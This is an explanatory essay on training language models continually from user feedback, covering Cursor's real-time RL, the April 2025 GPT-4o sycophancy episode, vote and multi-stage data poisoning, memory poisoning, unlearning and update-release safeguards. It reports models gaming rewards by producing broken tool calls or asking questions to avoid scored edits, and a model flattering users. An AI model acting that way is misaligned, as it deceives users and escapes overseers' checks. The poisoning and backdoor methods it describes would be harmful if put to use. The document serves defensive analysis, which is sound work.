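Some companies already train large language models continually on their users' behaviour, without any certificate to limit the damage. The best-documented example is Composer, which writes and edits code in Cursor, a program for software developers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in the company's own 2026 account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, that Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours.

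### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor uses reinforcement learning. The model acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. The basic update is:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × reward × gradient of the action's log-probability

A positive reward makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing. Each cycle has five steps:

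1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, which yields billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant losses in quality.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The speed matters because the update formula assumes that the model being trained also produced the actions. Old data therefore causes a problem similar to the stale gradients from an offline vehicle. Even with fresh data, Cursor finds the rewards so noisy that it needs large batches to make progress.

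Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Two of the three measures depend on user reactions much like those Cursor trains on, so the test is only partly independent of the training.

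An earlier model, Tab, predicts a developer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

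The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages compare similar work, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

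The same formula shows how false feedback could affect the model. Suppose honest users accept 20% of one kind of suggestion, so the model should learn to hold it back. Accounts that accept everything would need to supply just 6.25% of the responses to raise the acceptance rate to 25%. Neither of Cursor's write-ups discusses such attackers.

### How the rewards went wrong

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

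Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while discarding an example with a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. This difference in reward is enough to explain the broken calls, though Cursor describes them as deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, which in this case would earn −1, less than the −0.4 average for an honest attempt.

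The second fault was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised, though it hasn't published the new formula. Penalising every question would have been a mistake, because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request.

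In both cases, the model did better by taking an action that escaped scoring than by honestly attempting something difficult. Tab's reward of zero for silence works the same way, but Cursor intended it. Before training, an operator can list every action that earns zero reward and compare that with the reward for an honest attempt at a hard task. The operator should also measure how much work the model does, since the share of edits that users keep can rise just because the model avoids difficult ones.

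Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training than in a simulation, because real users complain and each complaint works like a bug report. This argument holds only for faults that users notice and dislike.

### Other developers

Few companies seem to update this fast. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of Trajectory, which builds systems that learn from customers' use. He called the present stage "pseudo-continual learning" because data arrives continuously but updates still happen in offline batches. A second AI Engineer conference report (2026) distinguishes one-time batches, daily batches and a single system that learns after each request, and places many businesses in the first category. Cognition, another maker of coding models, is more cautious. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research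 Update* reports that the company gave a small group of users early access and collected their feedback to tune the model's behaviour.

OpenClaw-RL, a research system from Princeton University, is at the other extreme. It updates the model while people are using it, scoring each answer from the user's next message or a tool's result, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. If the user repeats a question, that counts against the previous answer.

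Long tasks are difficult for all of these systems because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of a hundred steps went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor uses a form of the self-distillation described earlier. It inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would have with it. Malde reported that a similar method became unstable in a 120-billion-parameter model on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls, and the model increasingly filled its answers with words such as "wait" and "maybe". He also warned that if the hint contains the answer, the model may learn to skip the work of finding it. His team's remedies included an automatic filter that removes answers from hints.

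### Polite users and failed tasks

Feedback can mislead a model even when no one is attacking it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model do 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and train each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. The judge was a rule or a model, depending on the test. The model started with a score of about 13 out of 100, and the table gives the average score after 14 days.

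| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's judgement, with the user's comments | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then declined. Five runs with users' comments lasted a year and finished at an average of 5, below where they started.

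Kongsilp then trained a second model to read users' reactions. One version mistook polite thanks for approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model learned on the first night from one to three failed attempts that users had thanked it for, and its score fell to 3 or lower. It had learned little in the shop beyond completing purchases, and after learning from the failed attempts it mostly stopped buying.

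A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. It misread 1% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 16%. Four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome score for two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, apparently because clear verdicts were too rare. The fifth had collapsed after a single polite give-up.

In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. Reading feedback more accurately can't fix this, because the users never had the information they needed to judge the result.

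These were very small models with simulated users, some of whom Kongsilp designed, so the exact scores may not carry over to commercial systems. Across 97 of the shop runs, though, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81).

A user's next message can contain more detail than a vote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability the model gives each word of its answer with and without the user's reply as input. If someone asks for "yes or no" and then objects to a longer answer, the extra words become less likely when the objection is included, so training can target them. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a message may apply only to certain tasks or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

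### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

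Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on votes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes have a fifth of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they have two fifths, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when votes have a third of the weight, so a modest change in weights can reverse which behaviour the training favours.

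OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the few users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the results from users were positive. Votes were a new part of the reward and also one of the measures in the A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win votes was likely to do well on both.

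By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

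The episode is good evidence that users' votes can mislead a model's training without any release test detecting it. It shows less clearly how much the votes contributed to the problem, because OpenAI published no test of the update without them.

### False knowledge through votes

If well-meaning votes can do this, an attacker might use votes to teach a model something specific. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker can write prompts and vote on answers, but the model writes every answer, so the attacker gets it to give a chosen false answer some of the time and votes for that answer when it appears.

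The main tests trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a mix of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, learns from single positive or negative votes.

| Test | Poisoned records | Answers with the attacker's content |
|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures, two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 65% (5% before) |
| False financial news, two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) |
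| False financial news, two choices | 100 mixed with 10,000 honest ones | 73% |
| Insecure code, open task | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False facts, open question | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

General ability barely changed, so an ordinary test of knowledge would have missed the attack. In the news test, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, much as it did with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study.

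The attack did not change how the model answered open questions about the false facts, even with up to 5,000 records, of which as many as 40% were poisoned. This limits the claim considerably. Insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. With DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack had an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is much weaker.

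*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO experiment. Afterwards, two models ranked the poisoned answer above the good one in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 30% and 7% of tests when the models wrote their own answers. A likely reason is that DPO rewards the gap between the probabilities of two answers, which can widen while both answers remain unlikely. If the probability of a bad answer rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while that of the good one falls from 2% to 0.1%, the model now ranks the bad answer higher but hardly ever writes it. Multiple-choice tests can therefore greatly overstate how often users would see the false content.

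Nobody has shown this attack on a commercial service, where the provider may filter or sample votes. A provider could begin by ignoring votes on answers that mostly repeat the user's prompt, limiting the votes counted from each account, and asking the model open questions about topics that suddenly attract many similar votes.

### Poison at more than one stage

Developers usually train a language model first on example answers and then on preferences, and different people may supply the two datasets. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests containing a certain phrase.

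In the first stage, poisoning 2% of 4,500 examples of refusals, or 90 examples, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced its success almost to zero, which would normally look like a cure. But the backdoor was only inactive. When the preference data was poisoned too, the two attacks reinforced each other:

- With DPO, poisoned preferences alone needed 2% of the pairs to reach 100% success. After poisoning of just 0.5% of the refusal examples, 1% of the pairs was enough to come close to that.
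- With PPO, which first trains a separate model to predict preferences and then uses its scores as rewards, neither attack worked alone, even with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Together they did.

When a company updates its model every few hours, each update is another training stage. A few poisoned votes could bring back a backdoor that an earlier stage seemed to remove. The company therefore has to test the model after the whole sequence of stages, because finding no problem with one dataset doesn't show that the datasets are safe in combination.

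#### Removing the most influential pairs

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can only reverse preferences in an existing dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence. In the simple models it studies, reversing a pair changes its gradient by a fixed amount whatever the model currently predicts, so the operator can calculate in advance how much harm each reversal could do. The operator then removes the K most influential pairs, or gives them less weight, without trying to identify which pairs were reversed.

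The proven limit on an attack's effect can be higher with trimming than without it. Suppose an attacker reverses at most 100 of 10,000 pairs, the 100 largest influence scores average 0.15, and the next largest is 0.10. Without a defence, the attack can change the average gradient by at most 100 × 0.15/10,000 = 0.0015. After trimming, reversed pairs among the rest can change it by at most 100 × 0.10/9,900 = 0.0010, but the removal of honest pairs can change it by up to 0.0025. The total limit is therefore 0.0035, more than twice the limit without a defence.

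The same would happen with other numbers, because the formula for the trimmed limit includes the whole undefended limit as a term. The actual loss from trimming may be much smaller than its limit, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on high-influence pairs. The operator also has to guess K, and the proof doesn't extend to full language models.

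### Which feedback deserves most trust

A useful signal is hard to fake and close to the real goal. The table ranks the main signals from least to most trustworthy. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, since nobody seems to have compared how hard they all are to fake.

| Signal | Cost to fake | Closeness to the real goal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | One click | Low: shows that the user was pleased | Flattery wins votes |
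| Follow-up message | A sentence | Low to moderate | Users thank the model for failures or can't see the outcome |
| Edit kept | A working session with plausible code | Moderate | Users may keep faulty code they haven't read |
| Tests passed | High if the operator writes the tests, low if the user does | High for whatever the tests cover | The model may satisfy the tests without doing the job |
| Expert review | The attacker must deceive or corrupt a reviewer | Highest | Experts are slow and can review few answers |

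For the road authority, an app label is like a vote, a repair crew's report of what it found is like a test result, and an inspector's visit is expert review.

An operator can use the strongest signals, which are also the scarcest, to check the others. If experts review 200 randomly chosen answers with positive votes and find 30 wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The operator should calculate this rate separately for subjects such as health, where agreeable answers can do the most harm. It can then limit the total weight of votes and raise that limit only for subjects where votes agree with the experts.

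When a program checks a model's outputs and sets the rewards, training uses no preference labels, so reversed preferences can't affect it. But this works only for tasks whose results a program can check, and much of what people ask a language model to do can't be checked that way.

### Changing parameters or changing memory

An operator can also leave the model's parameters alone and let the assistant store notes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* observes that a model can act on a correction while the correction is in the conversation, but loses the improvement once it is gone. Stored memory lets the model see the correction again later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies assistants that learn only in this way, from feedback that arrives after each task. The simplest feedback is a single bit that shows whether the final database is correct. This is more like a test result than a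 user's vote, so the experiment doesn't show how well memory works when users are wrong or dishonest.

| | New parameters | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the change | Everyone who uses the new version | People whose assistant uses that memory |
| When it takes effect | After training and release | The next time the assistant retrieves the note |
| What staff can inspect | Mostly the model's behaviour | The note itself |
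| How to undo it | Restore an earlier version or retrain | Delete the note |
| How an attacker can get in | Votes and conversations used for training | Web pages, emails or documents that the assistant reads |

Memory poisoning means planting a false fact or instruction in this store. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* contrasts it with prompt injection, which tricks an assistant through the text it is reading and usually stops working when the conversation ends. A false memory can stay unused for weeks and then affect a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. Planting one requires no malware or stolen password, so ordinary security software may not detect it.

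Security specialists interviewed by IT Pro said that researchers had produced most of the known examples and that attackers weren't yet using the method widely. They gave no success rates or incident counts, so the size of the risk is unknown. Their advice resembles the rules for a replay buffer. Each memory should carry its source and date, and memories from doubtful sources should expire unless someone confirms them. A person should approve payments, contracts and other actions that are hard to reverse, because deleting a false memory afterwards won't undo them.

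An operator that trains on conversations also has to keep the two kinds of change separate. If a false memory shapes an assistant's answers and users approve of them, those answers could enter the training data and spread the error to all users. The log should record which memories the assistant retrieved for each answer, so that staff who delete a false memory can also remove the conversations it influenced from the training data.

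## Test, release, monitor and undo each update

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it had kept the earlier one. Any operator that trains on outside data also needs to be able to restore an earlier version, and needs tests that catch most bad versions before anyone uses them. The road authority should therefore treat each week's newly trained model as a candidate that must pass several stages before repair crews rely on it.

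| Stage | What the authority does | What should stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Saves the candidate as a checkpoint, a version that staff can release or restore later, and records a fingerprint of the file | The fingerprint changes, or the log of training records has gaps |
| Locked test | Runs the candidate, the current model and a fixed old version on the 2,000 locked labels | The candidate loses more than an agreed amount to either of the others |
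| Group tests | Tests old abilities, such as winter photos, and groups at risk, such as brick streets and each firm's patches | A clear loss in any group, even if overall accuracy rises |
| Shadow run | Lets the candidate classify live photos for a week without showing anyone its answers | It is usually wrong where it disagrees with the current model, or the disagreements cluster on one firm's patches |
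| Small release | Lets crews in a twentieth of the districts use its answers | Crews make more wasted trips, or inspectors find more missed damage |
| Full release | Widens to a quarter of the districts, then to all | The inspectors' weekly samples show a clear loss |

The authority should set the limits before it sees any results, because staff who have spent a week on an update may find reasons to excuse a poor score. An update takes about three weeks to reach every crew this way, which is acceptable because roads change slowly. Cursor, which can release a model every five hours, has to rely much more on its automatic tests.

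### What 2,000 locked labels can show

One model's score on the locked labels has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the authority tested two models on separate sets of the same size, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.95 points, so a real loss of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models classify the same photos. Suppose the candidate gets 40 photos wrong that the current model gets right, and 20 right that the current model gets wrong. The candidate has lost a net 20 photos, or one point. If the models were equally good, each of these 60 photos would be equally likely to favour either model, and the net difference would typically be about √60 = 7.7 photos. A loss of 20 is 2.6 times as large, and chance alone would produce a loss that big less than once in a hundred tests.

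Pairing helps most when the models are similar. If they disagreed on 200 photos, with the current model right on 110 of them and the candidate on 90, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 14 photos, so the same one-point loss could easily be bad luck.

Rare surfaces are hard to test because the locked photos include few of them. A surface that makes up 1% of the photos has only 20 examples. If the authority stops an update when at least six of the 20 are wrong, it will wrongly stop about 1% of updates that are still 90% accurate on that surface. But if accuracy has fallen to 70%, it will stop the update only 58% of the time. With 200 photos of the surface and a rule to stop at 30 errors, it would catch even a fall to 80% about 97% of the time. Labelling those photos takes the inspectors a week per surface, so the authority should start with the surfaces that somebody could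 profit from mislabelling.

The locked set is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. If one photo in 10,000 showed the yellow paint mark, the locked set's 2,000 photos would have only an 18% chance of including even one. Staff can add likely marks to test photos and see whether the answers change, but they can't try every possible mark.

The locked set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose staff train ten candidates that are no better than the current model, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one will look significantly better is 22%. The authority should log every test, including those of discarded candidates, and replace a quarter of the locked labels every 13 weeks. This would take about 38 new inspector labels a week.

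### Small losses that add up

Suppose each weekly update really lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, a net loss of four locked photos. That is about half the typical chance difference when two models disagree on 60 photos, so the authority would probably accept every update. After ten weeks, the model has lost two points. If the authority compares it with the version from ten weeks earlier, the net loss is 40 photos. Even if those two versions disagree on 200 photos, this is 2.8 times the typical chance difference, so the authority should easily notice it.

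Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. It can occur when researchers check only that each new drug is not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic programs in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured the percentage of ill patients a program detected and the percentage of healthy ones it cleared. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

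In one simulation, a developer repeatedly proposed models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching the two measures each time. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. The table shows the percentage of healthy patients that the last approved model cleared correctly. The percentage of ill patients it detected was almost the same.

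| Each candidate had to be acceptable compared with | Gradually worsening proposals | Proposals that rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| The last approved version | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| The first version | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Every approved version | 78.1 | 79.9 |

Comparing only with the last approved version let the small losses build up. Comparing only with the first version prevented this but let the program lose much of what it had since gained, because the first version was easy to beat. Only the comparison with every approved version did well in both cases. This comparison is easy for the authority to run, since each past version of its last layer has just 513 parameters.

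That policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds, or about 1.3% per round if divided equally. Suppose the authority tolerates a loss of one point and the two models disagree on 60 locked photos. If it accepts a 5% risk of approving a larger loss, it can pass a candidate that gets up to seven fewer photos right than the older version. At a 1.3% risk, the limit is two photos. The stricter rule also delays good updates. In a simulation with large, real improvements, it averaged 75.3% over the whole run, compared with 77.0% for the policy that used only the last approved version.

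The guarantee can fail for anyone who updates a model because the world is changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such limits on errors hold only if the data comes from the same distribution throughout. When Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking kept changing, the strict policy ended with a model that scored 63%, while the first version would have scored 77%. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

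The authority should also score models separately on photos from before and after a known change. If a candidate beats an old version on new surfaces but loses to it on old surfaces that are still in use, the model is forgetting. If the authority has tightened its definition of damage, it has to relabel the locked photos before comparing versions, or the old version will score higher because it follows the old standard.

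### Run the candidate unseen, then release it to a few users

Live photos can reveal faults that the locked set misses. Suppose that in the shadow run the candidate and the current model disagree on 3% of the week's 55,200 photos, or about 1,650. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. Inspectors label a random 100 of these photos without seeing either model's answer. If the candidate is right on 35 and the current model on 65, the candidate's accuracy on live photos is about 3% × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.9 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.3 points. A random 100 from the whole week would include only about three disagreements, too few to compare the models.

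Even without new labels, the pattern of disagreements can expose a targeted attack. One firm's repair patches appear in about 600 of the week's photos. If the candidate has changed its answer on 400 of them, photos of these patches account for about a quarter of all disagreements but only 1.1% of the week's photos. The authority should then hold the update until inspectors have visited some of the patches. But a shadow run won't reveal a backdoor if nobody has sent a photo with the mark.

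A small release is needed because a shadow run also can't show how people react to the new answers. If the candidate wrongly classifies a damaged road as sound, no crew goes there and nobody reports the mistake, so the next week's data contains nothing to correct it. In this feedback loop, the model's output changes the data it later receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists such loops among the causes of shifts in a model's data. Inspectors therefore need to visit some of the roads classified as sound.

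The small release is a weak statistical test. If one crew trip in ten normally finds nothing to repair, the rate over 200 trips has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so only a rise of about five points or more would stand out. Its main benefit is that a serious fault affects few people. The authority should pick the districts at random and keep the list from contractors, who might otherwise behave well there until the trial ends. The authority should also measure something that training doesn't reward, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

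After full release, the authority can swap the roles and run the previous version in shadow mode. Inspectors can then keep checking cases where the two versions disagree, and the old one stays ready to take over. Staff should agree in advance what loss triggers a return to the old version and who may order it at night or on a weekend. They should also practise the switch, since a checkpoint that nobody has restored may fail to load.

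### What the log must contain

To undo an update, the authority has to know which records went into which version. The table shows part of the log entry for one falsely labelled photo.

| Field | Example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Firm 7, vehicle 3 | Staff can find everything else from that firm |
| Times | Taken 2 March, arrived 20 March, first used 23 March | Staff can pick the last checkpoint before the photo's first use |
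| Weight | 0.5 | Staff can calculate how much influence the firm had |
| Filter decision | Accepted by filter version 4 with a score of 0.7 | Staff can recheck other records that the same filter only just accepted |
| Checkpoints | Versions 12 to 21 | Staff can see which released models learned from it |

Each entry should also include a fingerprint of the photo and its label. For every checkpoint, the log needs to include the versions of the training program, reference set and trust scores, as well as the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the photos). At 200 bytes per entry, a year of entries takes up less than 600 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the space the photos need.

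An insider who can edit the log can hide an attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends a signed, append-only ledger. Staff can add entries to it but can't alter old ones without detection, and anyone who revises a record signs the revision. The training program checks the database's certificate before each run and stops if the check fails. These measures should expose the employee in the threat model who relabels photos in storage, unless that person also controls the signing keys.

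The NSA also advises operators not to store suspicious data. Quarantining it seems better, because staff may need the false records to recognise similar ones.

### Three ways to undo an update

#### Rollback

A rollback restores a checkpoint from before the bad data arrived. It takes minutes, but the model loses everything useful it has learned since. If an inspector finds the contractor's 50 false labels ten weeks late, a rollback discards what the model learned from about 550,000 other records. The authority must also restore the filter settings and trust scores from that date and exclude the false labels from future training, or the next update will bring the problem back. Rollback is best as an emergency measure while staff prepare a permanent repair.

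#### Retraining without the bad data

For a permanent repair, the authority can delete the false labels and retrain from its log. For a large language model, restoring the last clean checkpoint and repeating the later updates without the bad records requires less training. In the example, it means repeating ten weeks' worth of training instead of all the training the model has ever had.

Both methods fail if staff find only some of the bad records. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, using small photographs and medical images. In most tests they altered 1% of the training images, either by adding a white patch as a backdoor trigger or by swapping labels between two classes. Retraining did not remove the harm even after they deleted 80% of the altered images, which would leave 100 altered images in a dataset of 50,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk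 via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects ordinary retraining as the standard of success in this situation, although it is the usual standard for requests to delete private data.

The authority should therefore treat the false labels it finds as a sample of those the firm sent. The firm sent about 5,000 photos during the ten weeks. If inspectors recheck a random 100 and find four false labels, there could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 500 among all the photos. It is safer to leave out all 5,000 and have inspectors photograph some of the firm's patches again, since few other sources cover them.

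#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's parameters to remove the effect of chosen records without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the original training effort. The table shows accuracy on small photographs after an availability attack that poisoned 1,250 of 50,000 training images.

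| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 69.6 |
| Extra training on the clean images | 86.7 |
| SCRUB, which uses a teacher and a student model | 84.2 |
| Extra training of the last layers only | 63.8 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3 |
| Training steps reversed for the poisoned images | 10.0 |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2 |

The best methods repaired most of the damage, and Pawelczyk and colleagues overstate their own results when they conclude that SCRUB completely failed against this attack. The results for targeted attacks are more worrying, because extra training on clean images typically failed to remove their effects. The model's general accuracy stayed competitive, so an operator who checked only that would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. No method removed every kind of poison, and some that helped with an image classifier failed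 with a language model. Both models were small, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned records move the parameters further than the same number of clean records would, so a short repair can't fully reverse the change. The second is that poisoned records move the parameters in directions that clean records barely affect. The road classifier's parameter for the yellow mark is an extreme case, because clean photos never change it. Tests on simple linear models supported both explanations, but nobody has confirmed them for large networks.

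The same study describes a useful way to check a repair. Before training, the operator adds faint random noise to some images and keeps a copy of the noise. After unlearning, the operator calculates how closely the model's gradient for each original image matches the noise added to its altered copy. If no trace remains, the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 500 images, the average has a standard error of 0.045, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence of leftover influence. Traces remained after all eight methods, even though most did well on the usual test, which checks only whether the model's loss on the removed records is suspiciously low.

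One of the eight methods, Selective Synaptic Dampening, may help when staff have identified only some of the poisoned records. It shrinks parameters that matter much more for the known bad records than for the rest. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed the white-patch backdoor when only 10% of the altered images had been identified, but overall accuracy fell noticeably. It failed completely on swapped labels, probably because they affect parameters that the model needs for ordinary photos, whereas a backdoor depends on a few parameters that clean images hardly use. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version that reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

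*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 falsely labelled images but not with 5,000. For the road authority, which can retrain its last layer overnight, none of these methods is worth the uncertainty.

Deletion can be part of an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds harmful records along with others that mask their effect, then asks the operator to delete the masking records. A contractor could justify such a request by saying that certain photos show customers' premises. The authority should therefore treat the model produced by any deletion as a new candidate and put it through every stage.

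### Legal and official requirements

#### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans that could make a system robust, and a tested rollback would be a sensible part of such a plan.

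High-risk systems must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the technical measures have to address data and model poisoning where appropriate. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers intruders, but it may not cover a contractor who is allowed to upload photos and labels them falsely, so an operator shouldn't assume that complying with the law protects it from its own suppliers.

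These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that count as high-risk because of how they are used, and the later one for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The road authority would need legal advice on whether its classifier is high-risk. The Act's list includes safety components in the management of road traffic, but a program that helps schedule repairs may fall outside it.

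#### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt more directly with repeated updates. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can seek approval for future changes in advance by submitting a plan. Innolitics, a medical software company, says the plan should cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that, once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one. Any other change may need a new review.

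The road authority could adopt the same arrangement voluntarily. Its plan might allow weekly retraining of the last layer within fixed test limits, but require a full review before anyone replaces the image network, adds a source or raises the app's cap. Fixing the limits in the plan would also stop staff from loosening them to approve a disappointing candidate.

#### The joint guidance on data security

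CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the joint guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is advisory and carries no penalties. Its most relevant advice for a model that keeps learning is to verify and validate the system each time new data or user feedback enters it. It also advises operators to clean the data before every training run, including small adjustments to an existing model.

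Two of its other suggestions are weaker. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, but sudden frosts and "Boiling Frog" attacks are exceptions. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, so that the model forgets it. Souly and colleagues' later experiments with 250 poisoned documents give good reason to doubt that this works against backdoors.
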